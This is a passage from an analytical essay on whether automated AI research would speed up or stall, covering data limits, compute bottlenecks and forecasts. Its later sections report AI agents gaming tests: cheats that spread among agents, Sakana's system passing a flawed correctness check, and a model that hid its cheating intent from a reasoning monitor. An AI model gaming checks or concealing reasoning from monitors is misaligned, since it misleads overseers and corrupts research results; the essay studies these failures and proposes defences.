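The objection is even stronger if a paradigm means something as broad as trained neural networks. The estimates for language models and image recognition use data from about 2012 onward, when neural networks were already outperforming other methods. That period includes the switch to the transformer but no change as large as the one from hand-written rules to learning. The estimates therefore cover the first dozen years of a successful paradigm, when one would expect r to be highest.

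Amdahl's law can also turn an acceleration into what *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) calls a growth spurt. If AI researchers can improve only one of two equally costly steps in training a model, making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost from 100 units to 55, but a second tenfold reduction cuts it only to 50.5. Some steps also have a limit to how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

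Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making existing models run faster, and least in designing new architectures. A laboratory could therefore report large speedups for a year or two, then stall when further progress needed a new idea. They also estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain itself. For that, a one-point gain on a common index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Recently it has made research about 9% more productive, though the figure is rising.

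AI probably has a lot of room left to improve, though not necessarily within the current paradigm. Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. People are therefore evidence that much more efficient learning is possible. The value of r must eventually fall to zero at some physical limit, but nobody has given a good reason to think that limit is just above human ability.

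### Running short of data

A shortage of new data is the most specific reason to expect the current paradigm to slow down. Language models learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028.

AI companies have responded by having models generate their own training data. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A model attempts many problems, and training uses only the solutions that pass. AI research is partly like this, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the new version is better.

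Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, doubts that this covers enough of the job. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer, he argues that much of what AI researchers need to know has never been written down, including how to judge which projects are promising, coordinate dozens of them, and run a huge computing cluster. Companies could collect such data by recording skilled people at work, but Reed expects that this would take months, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the recordings would take even longer.

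Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for training AI models and already has this problem. To train models to resist malicious instructions, it needs experts who can invent realistic attacks, and there are few to hire. McIntyre says that trying to go faster produces "slop".

Davidson is more optimistic. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed far more practice, so a much better way of learning must exist. If automated researchers found it, the shortage of data would matter much less. This is a good argument that a solution exists, but it doesn't show how long the search would take, and automated researchers would have to find something close to a new paradigm.

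A shortage of data would probably slow AI down unevenly. It should slow progress least in work that a computer can check, including much of AI research, and more in fields such as medicine, where evidence comes from slow trials. But research also depends on decisions that take years to prove right or wrong, and models have very few examples of those to learn from. A model could therefore become excellent at improving code but stay mediocre at choosing what to work on.

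### How breakthroughs narrow a field

To find a new paradigm, someone usually has to be working on something other than the old one. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025 to study whether a paradigm's success makes such work rarer.

One study took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly the field's attention was spread among them, on a scale where 0 means perfectly evenly. The score stayed nearly flat from 1990 until 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to more than 55%. When researchers changed their main area, they moved into AI 54% of the time.

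The study also tracked when ideas became established and when they died out, counting each noun as an idea. A noun was established once at least ten papers had used it in each of two consecutive years, and dead after three years below that level. New ideas multiplied after AlexNet in 2012, and again after the transformer. The number of active ideas later fell a little below what the researchers' growth curve predicted in the AlexNet cycle, and far below it in the transformer cycle. The researchers see early signs of the same decline since large language models arrived, but say too few years have passed since 2022 to be sure. Structural biology went through a similar cycle after two breakthroughs in that field.

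Lu and colleagues conclude that a dominant paradigm uses up the variety that its successor would have come from. The evidence that research has narrowed is good, but the evidence that this delays the next breakthrough is much weaker. Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out that researchers can describe a new method in old words, and that a fashionable noun may not reflect a discovery. The dataset also leaves out unpublished work at companies, where much of the leading research now happens. The study's AI category is broad enough to include fuzzy logic, evolutionary algorithms and recommendation systems, so a researcher who moved into AI did not necessarily move to transformers.

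AI also did better than the rest of computer science, with more new ideas and fewer that died out. The field made some of its fastest progress while its attention was narrowing. Concentrating on one paradigm may be an efficient way to develop it while it is still productive, and the harm, if any, would come later.

The study's simulation of peer review may be more relevant to automated research. It has 100 scientists, five of whom submit ten times as many papers as the others. Reviewers give higher scores to work close to their own interests. When scientists who submit more papers also review more, the accepted papers cluster around the interests of those five. This result is partly built in, because the simulation penalizes distance from a reviewer's interests much more heavily than low quality. Even so, a laboratory where copies of one model write and grade all the proposals would have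 an extreme version of the same problem.

### Many copies, one taste

If each of a thousand people with different backgrounds has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of pursuing an unpopular idea, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Copies of one model are not independent. If its training leads it to rate an idea as worthless, a million copies may be no more likely than one to pursue it. Random differences between copies help a little, but they mostly produce variations on ideas that the model already favors.

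In the growth equation, this kind of duplication lowers λ. If β is 0.5, reducing λ from 0.6 to 0.4 means that each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 7% instead of raising it by 7%. A shared blind spot could therefore cause research to slow down rather than speed up, even if each copy is an excellent researcher.

Experiments have found that language models can produce good ideas but tend to repeat themselves. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto of Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers to write or review proposals on language processing. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more original than the human experts' ideas, and perhaps slightly less practical. But when the team had the model generate 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. In a follow-up in 2025, 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas. Once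 reviewers could see the results, ratings fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's advantage disappeared.

Those experiments used models that are now old, and newer systems do more than generate a list. *EvoGens* (2026), for example, describes a method that searches over a population of ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compares several systems that develop proposals in stages. One of them, The AI Scientist-v2, completed only 153 of 200 requested ideas when it ran on the model GLM-5.2. In 44 of the other 47 attempts, it spent all three rounds searching the literature without finalizing a proposal. The study's own method starts every run from the same collection of up to 20 papers on the topic. That keeps proposals connected to real research, but it might also keep them close to existing work.

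Researchers don't yet know how strongly copies of one model share blind spots in a working laboratory. A laboratory could test this by giving the same research problem to several different models and to several copies of one model, then comparing how many distinct approaches each group tried.

### What the mathematical results show

AI's record in mathematics in 2026 is the best evidence that models can find ideas that people have missed. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, looked at the 100 open problems that mathematicians mention most often. It counted 32 as solved by AI in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, slightly less than their share of recent human results, which suggests that AI did more than search faster for exceptions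 to famous conjectures.

Experts had worked on many of these problems for decades, so the obvious approaches had presumably failed. This makes it hard to argue that models can only rearrange what people already know how to do. AM, by contrast, stopped finding much of interest once it needed rules of thumb that Lenat had not written.

Mathematics is still an easier case than a search for a new paradigm. People had already chosen the problems, and anyone could recognize a success, because a proof is either right or wrong. A new approach to AI usually starts out worse than the old one, and no test can show that it will be better in ten years. Some of the mathematics also used known methods. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, reports that AI-assisted searches broke a record for elliptic curves, a type of equation, using a technique pioneered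 by a mathematician in 2006.

Reed thinks even very good automated researchers will be worse at inventing paradigms. The mathematical results count against a strong version of that view, since solving an old problem often requires a new method. But we can't infer from them whether a model would have kept working on neural networks in 1995, when other methods were doing better.

Automated researchers might also succeed with approaches that people gave up because they took too much work. Eth and Davidson suggest that if computing power for experiments were scarce and AI labor plentiful, the field might stop training its systems and design them explicitly instead. That would be a partial return to symbolic AI, this time with enough labor to maintain the rules, though judging by Cyc, labor alone would not fix the brittleness of such systems.

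### The price of a minority

Nobody can reliably predict the next paradigm. Lu and colleagues argue for protecting a variety of research because, they say, neither citation patterns nor peer review can predict it. Protecting that variety is hard for human institutions because researchers are scarce and each unusual project takes up one researcher's career, but in automated research the labor would be very cheap.

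Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers per company on a calculation about computing power. OpenAI has enough to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a person does in a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten in either direction. Even at the low end of 2 million, 1% of the AI workforce would be 20,000 researchers, several times as many as a leading company employs now.

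Reserving some automated researchers for unpopular ideas would hardly slow the main program. If λ, the exponent on research labor, is 0.6, taking away 1% of the labor slows progress by 0.6%, and taking away 10% slows it by about 6%. The experiments would slow the main program more, since a new approach may need a large training run before anyone can tell whether it works.

It would also be hard to let the minority of projects on unpopular approaches continue. Neural networks trailed their rivals for much of the 26 years between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet. Automated research might compress those years into months, but a manager who compared every project with the best current model each week would still close the eventual winner too early. A fairer test would be whether a project improves steadily with more computing power, as chess programs did.

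The minority would also have to actually disagree with the majority. A company could instruct some copies of its model to defend ideas that the others reject, but those copies would still have the same training and might defend the ideas badly. Models from other companies, models trained on different data, and human researchers would be more likely to notice something that the majority had missed. Competing laboratories provide some of this variety without trying to, as long as they don't all train their models in the same way.

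## Would automated research run short of computing power?

Even researchers with many varied ideas have to test them, which in AI usually means running experiments on chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's computing power could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. If a company with 5,000 human researchers added that many automated ones but no more chips for experiments, each researcher's share of those chips would fall to about 1/4,000 of what it was.

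Researchers waiting for chips can still plan tests more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, and learn more from old results. The danger of a hardware stall depends on how soon this work stops helping.

### How far labor can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of computing power. If laboratories respond by using 5% more computing power per researcher, σ is 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is 2. Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

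The usual formula for research output F, with computing power K, labor L and equal weights on the two, is:

F = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is exactly 1, the formula turns into F = √(K · L).

K, L and F all start at 1, then labor rises to 100 while computing power stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F = 1/(½ + ½ · 0.01) = 1.98. If σ is 1, then F = √100 = 10. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and F = (½ + ½ · 10)² = 30.25. The table adds a fourth value of σ and a much larger workforce.

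| σ | Output with 100 times the labor | Output with a million times the labor | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | none |

If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits output no matter how many researchers join. Better software can add researchers, but it can't speed up research indefinitely, so progress eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. Even if σ is exactly 1, with equal weights on chips and researchers, r (the returns to research effort) would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 for research to keep accelerating. But if σ is only slightly below 1, the limit may be so high that it hardly matters for years.

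### Four companies, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the rental price of the chips the company was probably using, and its research compute. They then looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to chip prices.

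They modeled research's need for computing power in two ways. The baseline counts raw computing power, so a given amount of computation is as useful in 2024 as in 2014. The alternative counts experiments close in size to the company's largest model. If that model becomes ten times bigger, the same number of experiments takes ten times the computing power.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, was 2.58, which would mean that labor can replace computing power very well. The alternative estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

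The same data can support both answers because chips got cheaper while models got bigger. If the price of computation falls to a tenth while the largest model comes to need 100 times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. Over the period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power and a shrinking share on wages. If they needed raw computation, they were buying more of what had become cheap, which suggests it could replace staff. If they needed full-size experiments, they were spending more on something that had become expensive, presumably because staff could not replace it.

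Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and describe the results as qualitatively similar. The alternative estimate stayed close to zero or below it. The baseline estimate was less stable, and fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when chip prices were calculated by another method. At 0.89, under the equal-weights formula, 100 times the labor would raise output about sevenfold, and no amount of added labor could raise it more than about 325-fold.

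The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but the alternative version depends on how the ratio changed, and their assumption rules out any change. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio itself is also in doubt. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume in one calculation that training takes only a tenth of the total, which would make research compute nine times as large as training compute.

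The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research. We can learn little from a company that hires 30% more staff while its chips get cheaper about what would happen if a company suddenly had a thousand times the labor.

### Small tests and cheap tests

The two estimates rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Often they don't have to, because researchers can train a series of small models, plot how the error falls as the models get bigger, and extend the curve. Chan and colleagues point out that such predictions already work from very small scales. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test.

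In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed saving of this kind does not change σ. It lets both human and automated researchers run a thousand times as many experiments, after which the number of experiments is again the limit. Automated researchers would avoid this limit only if they kept getting better at learning from small tests, so that they could use tests a millionth of full size, then a billionth.

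Some methods also look unimpressive in small tests. The transformer, for example, improves performance greatly in large training runs but much less in small ones. A laboratory that could run only small tests might have dropped it, as researchers dropped neural networks in the 1960s.

Automated researchers could also look for improvements that take little computing power to test. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%. Faster code is easy to check, because it only has to give the same answer in less time. Changes meant to improve a large model's judgment are harder to test with little computing power.

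More efficient software reduces the computing power needed for experiments, but Whitfill and Wu note that it reduces the computing power needed for the largest training runs by the same proportion. If the laboratory uses the gain to train a more capable model, experiments near that model's level will need no less computing power than experiments near the previous model's level did. The laboratory could instead keep its largest model at the same level for a while and use the freed computing power for more experiments, but it would risk falling behind competitors.

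### What sped up Anthropic's research

Anthropic's recent acceleration is a partial test of whether chips are already a tight limit. If they were, adding AI labor should hardly have helped. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labor has already made research there about twice as fast, which rules out the strictest views of the hardware limit. In the equal-weights formula, for example, a σ of 0.5 would mean that labor had already contributed all it ever could. Davidson still thinks experiments could become the limit later, and calls the evidence for an accelerating feedback loop far from overwhelming.

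The argument assumes that only labor sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but experiments also use compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. It uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ is again 1. Under this formula, doubling labor alone makes research 46% faster, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. Allowing for extra research compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

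If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's record is much weaker evidence that labor can replace chips. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power. A few years of such figures from several companies would give a much better estimate of σ than one guessed ratio.

### If computing power grows more slowly

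Whitfill, Snodin and Becker asked what would happen if computing power kept growing, but more slowly. They measured progress by AI's time horizon. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR estimates time horizons by timing people on a large set of tasks, mostly software work, and then giving AI systems the same tasks.

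In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by software quality, and the software improves at a rate set by the computing power used for experiments. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while computing power grew at a steady rate. Given these trends, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

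To project future progress, they used OpenAI's forecast of its computing budget up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the slower growth would continue. On these assumptions, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds at them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than it would if the earlier trend continued. This delay is longer because the milestone is further away, so more of the progress toward it happens in the years of slower growth.

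As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same software, so differences between them come mostly from training compute. Ten times the compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long, with some sign that the gains shrink in the largest models. If they do shrink, the delays would be longer, and models would reach 50% success on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two.

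The model assumes there is no feedback loop driven by software alone. Its main equations do not include research labor, so adding a million automated researchers would not change its forecast. The seven-year delay is therefore what the model forecasts if chips are the limit, and it is not evidence that they are.

An appendix adds human labor to the calculation, and halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. This assumes that labor grows as fast as OpenAI's staff, about 1.6-fold a year. By the same formula, labor would have to grow very roughly tenfold a year to cancel out the slowdown. Automated labor might grow that fast, at least for a while, given how quickly OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in hours worked.

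### A trend that sped up

The time horizon has grown much faster since the model's data ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best public models now complete 27-hour tasks half the time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings more. At the current pace, models would reach that horizon around September 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's forecast begins.

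In the model, the time horizon can grow twice as fast only if computing power does too. Computing power may have grown that fast, if Tadepalli is right about experiments. Or the model may omit something important, such as AI labor or a change of method. Chan and colleagues date the faster trend to 2024, when AI systems did little of the research, so automation cannot explain all of it. Davidson attributes part of the recent speedup to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier. We can't tell from either explanation what will happen when computing power grows more slowly, because that has not happened yet.

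The trend is also less precise than a single doubling time suggests. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a newly released model reached about 12 hours, which made the forecast look much too cautious (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few very long tasks. At today's pace, that range covers 13 months of progress. METR has since added longer tasks.

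Measurements from inside companies give much shorter time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work with estimates that extend METR's trend using a general index of AI capability. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that AI is improving more slowly on some parts of real work than on the tests. If performance on real work trailed the tests by a fixed delay, a 33-fold gap would amount to about 18 months at the current pace.

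AI models may lack the judgment to choose good experiments. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff did not consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers save computing power mainly by choosing the right experiments, so those who code quickly but choose poorly would use up the available supply sooner.

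### The time each round takes

Using AI to improve AI also takes time, and extra chips cannot always shorten it. A laboratory uses its current AI systems to build better ones, then uses those to build the next. Ord calls the length of each round the "generation time" and argues that earlier models of accelerating research neglected it.

A thought experiment by the AI theorist Ray Solomonoff shows why a minimum time for each doubling of computer speed matters. Suppose AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and the first doubling takes two years. The researchers are then twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, speed would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the fourth and fifth take three months each. The computers are 32 times faster after four years, and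 their speed keeps doubling every three months.

Ord proves that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however short, growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date. Growth can still accelerate if each round brings a bigger improvement than the last. Ord guesses that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a faster rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

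Some rounds of improvement can take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software that organizes its own work. But this improves only a small part of the system, so Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model improves too. Better training methods take months to produce results, and developing a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades.

Training runs, which can take three months or more, are probably the most important fixed delay for software research. Laboratories can partly avoid the wait by training a finished model further, or by finding methods that reach the same level with less computation. They can also stop a run sooner, but a one-month run does only a third of the computation of a three-month run on the same chips. That would make the time horizon about 40% shorter, by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate. At the current pace,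 finishing two months sooner would therefore lose about two and a half months of progress.

Progress could still be fast even if it stopped accelerating. Ord points out that research running steadily at ten times the human pace would produce a decade of progress every year.

### If the supply of chips froze

Planned investment for 2027 is still rising, so a complete freeze would probably take a shock from outside the market, such as damage to the main chip factories. Suppose one happened, and AI companies got no new chips but kept running their old ones.

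The largest training runs could then grow only by taking chips from other work or by lasting longer. Doubling a run's computation by extending it would also double the wait for results. The number of full-size experiments would stop growing unless laboratories trained smaller models. Researchers would also miss any methods that work only at larger scales, and Davidson thinks much of the progress in AI software may depend on such methods.

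Existing models would continue to work, and so would the automated researchers, because Chan and colleagues based their estimate of 20 million on chips that OpenAI already has. These researchers could still make code faster, improve finished models with further training, and test ideas on small models.

How much this would achieve depends on σ. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that AI software has been improving about 3.5-fold a year, a pace that would make it more than 500 times better in five years. If chips were frozen for those five years, extra labor contributed nothing, and ideas got harder to find at roughly the rate that past data suggest (a β of about 1), software would become only about seven times better. The time horizon would become only about two and a half times as long. If labor could easily replace chips, research might instead keep accelerating through the freeze.

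AI laboratories have worked with roughly fixed computing power before. According to Moravec, a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Those computers were too weak to train useful neural networks, but today's chips can run millions of automated researchers, so a freeze in computing power now would leave far more room for progress in software.

Companies could also move chips to research from other uses. *State of play of AI progress*, a skeptical essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, says Meta trained Llama 3 on only 16,000 of its 400,000 graphics processors. The essay argues that leading laboratories are too short of computing power to let automated researchers use it freely. This argument is partly out of date, since OpenAI's researchers now use a great deal of computing power on agents.

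The essay also suggests judging how companies rate their own research by the share of computing power they give it. If more computing power reliably brought much faster progress, they would move chips from paying customers to research. A falling share for research would suggest that they expect better returns from selling the models they already have.

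## Would funders and governments lose trust in automated research?

Companies can keep buying chips for research only while investors and lenders believe the results will repay them. Past sponsors of AI research lost that belief. Researchers and companies had led them to expect translation without human help, general-purpose robots and expert systems that were easy to build. AI companies still make promises, some of them about automated research itself. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028.

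### Thirteen promises kept on time

In December 2026 Huxiu published a count of 239 public predictions and promises about AI, the earliest from 1958, each with a target year. It reported that about 10% were kept on time, which matches 13 of the 124 for which it gives an outcome. Of the rest of those 124, 5 were kept late, 17 were kept in part, and 89 have not been kept. The remaining 115 are presumably not due yet or too vague to judge.

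The five promises that were kept late took roughly two to four times as long as promised. For the 89 unkept ones, the median wait so far is 3.7 times the promised time. Ford said in 2016 that it would launch a car without a steering wheel or pedals in 2021. In 2022, Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their self-driving company.

The sample leans heavily toward self-driving, which accounts for 95 of the promises, and toward Elon Musk, who made 78. Musk does not lower the average. Counting promises that are not yet due, he kept 5 of 78 on time (6%) and everyone else kept 8 of 161 (5%). The emphasis on cars matters more, because a self-driving car has to be safe on real streets, where the last few kinds of error can take years to remove, whereas most AI research takes place on computers. A list of promises also leaves out anything that arrived before somebody had promised it.

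After early promises failed, investment in self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026 (all in 2025 dollars). Investors were choosier the second time. Waymo alone received 68% of the money from 2024 to 2026, whereas the top recipient in the first boom received 23%. So funders can lose trust in most of the companies in a field without giving up on the technology. Huxiu adds that much research would never have received funding without an over-optimistic timetable.

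### Forecasts that ran slow, then fast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has recently been wrong in both directions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, newer data had raised that estimate to about 75%.

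Then the group's forecasts moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents were improving faster than the group had expected. Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed.

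METR's study of Anthropic changed forecasts a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used its estimates to calculate in November that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI.

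This forecast depends on how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. The figure of 1.7 fits a twofold speedup of which AI accounts for 80%, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. If AI accounts for less than half, as Tadepalli argues, the same calculation gives less than about 1.4.

Companies' promises about products have usually come true late, if at all, while some careful forecasts of what AI can do on a computer have recently been too cautious. Funders who get results early have no reason to lose trust. Governments may instead be alarmed, and in 2026 some of the pressure to slow AI research came from people worried by how well it was going.

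### How training can reward false success

Overpromising once came only from people, but automated researchers can also report success they have not achieved. One version of this is reward hacking, in which a system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Training can teach a model to cheat without anybody intending it. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at very hard programming tasks, and an automatic check scores them. In 9,800 attempts the model works honestly and passes 1% of the time, for 98 passes. In the other 200 it cheats, for example by writing code that just returns the answers the check expects, and passes 90% of the time, for 180 passes. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that passed. Only 2% of the attempts were cheats, but 65% of the passes were, so the next version will cheat more. The problem is worst on the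 hardest tasks, where honest passes are rare, and a company that wants new discoveries will set many such tasks.

Punishing a model for the cheating a monitor catches can make its cheating harder to detect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a monitor could detect cheating by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and optimized hard, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to.

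### Cheating that spreads

Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution fails. Their instructions were not to bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it. In most experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

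The table gives results from four of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |

Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission to cheat. After reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who did not see the sentence. But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because many agents also copied rejected cheats, which showed them code that passed a test their own correct code had failed.

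The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent identified the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record had already labeled the cheat as accepted. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Three rounds after the first agents copied the cheat, 30% of agents were cheating, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

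A real laboratory would not necessarily do as badly. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the large networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The tests were also impossible to pass honestly, although research agents face a similar situation when an idea doesn't work and they have to say so.

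### A speedup that was a bug

A public case of this came from the Japanese company Sakana AI in February 2025. Its automated system, the AI CUDA Engineer, rewrote the small programs that do the arithmetic for AI models on Nvidia's chips. Sakana announced that the new programs often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones, and published many of them.

Within days, outside programmers found that some of the gains were false. One program that appeared to run about 150 times faster than the original was really three times slower. Sakana admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the test code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologized and started revising its test code and its paper.

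Sakana missed the mistake even though it is easy to check whether code runs faster. Outsiders caught it quickly because they could run the code themselves, which they cannot do with most of the work inside a leading AI company.

### Rising scores, stalled research

False results on a larger scale could stall a laboratory while its own figures kept improving. Suppose its agents propose 1,000 changes to a model each month, of which 20 would help. An internal test passes 16 of those 20 and 1% of the other 980, or about 10, so the laboratory adopts 26 changes. Then the agents learn to game the test, so that it passes 10% of the useless changes, or 98. The laboratory now adopts 114 changes a month, more than four times as many as before, but still only 16 of them help. The share of adopted changes that help has fallen from 62% to 14%.

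Progress would then slow, because agents would design new experiments around false results and use scarce computing power to run them. People might take a long time to notice. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents could produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 people could read full-time. Nobody needs to read all of it, since many results can be checked without reading the reasoning behind them. But people tend to stop double-checking a system after it has been right a few times.

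From outside, this would look much like a research approach that had run out of ideas. The company would announce many improvements, but customers would see little difference, and funders might conclude that the approach had failed when the fault was in the tests. Funders would also have reason to doubt every figure the company had published before.

Nothing suggests that this is happening on a large scale now. METR, which writes and scores its own tests, also finds rapid improvement, although OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work suggest smaller gains.

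### Checks that are hard to game

Hidden tests are the simplest protection. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. DARPA's speech program used the same principle in the 1980s.

A hidden test becomes less reliable if agents can use it too often. Suppose they submit 10,000 versions of a model that are all equally good, and luck typically moves a score up or down by one point. The top score will be almost four points above average, although nobody has cheated. To avoid being misled, the laboratory can test that version again on new material.

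Machine-checked proofs give much stronger protection where they apply. The author, human or AI, writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. This works even if the author is dishonest, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it does. A proof can also guarantee that a fast program always gives the same answers as a slow one. Requiring such a proof would have exposed any of Sakana's programs that gave wrong answers.

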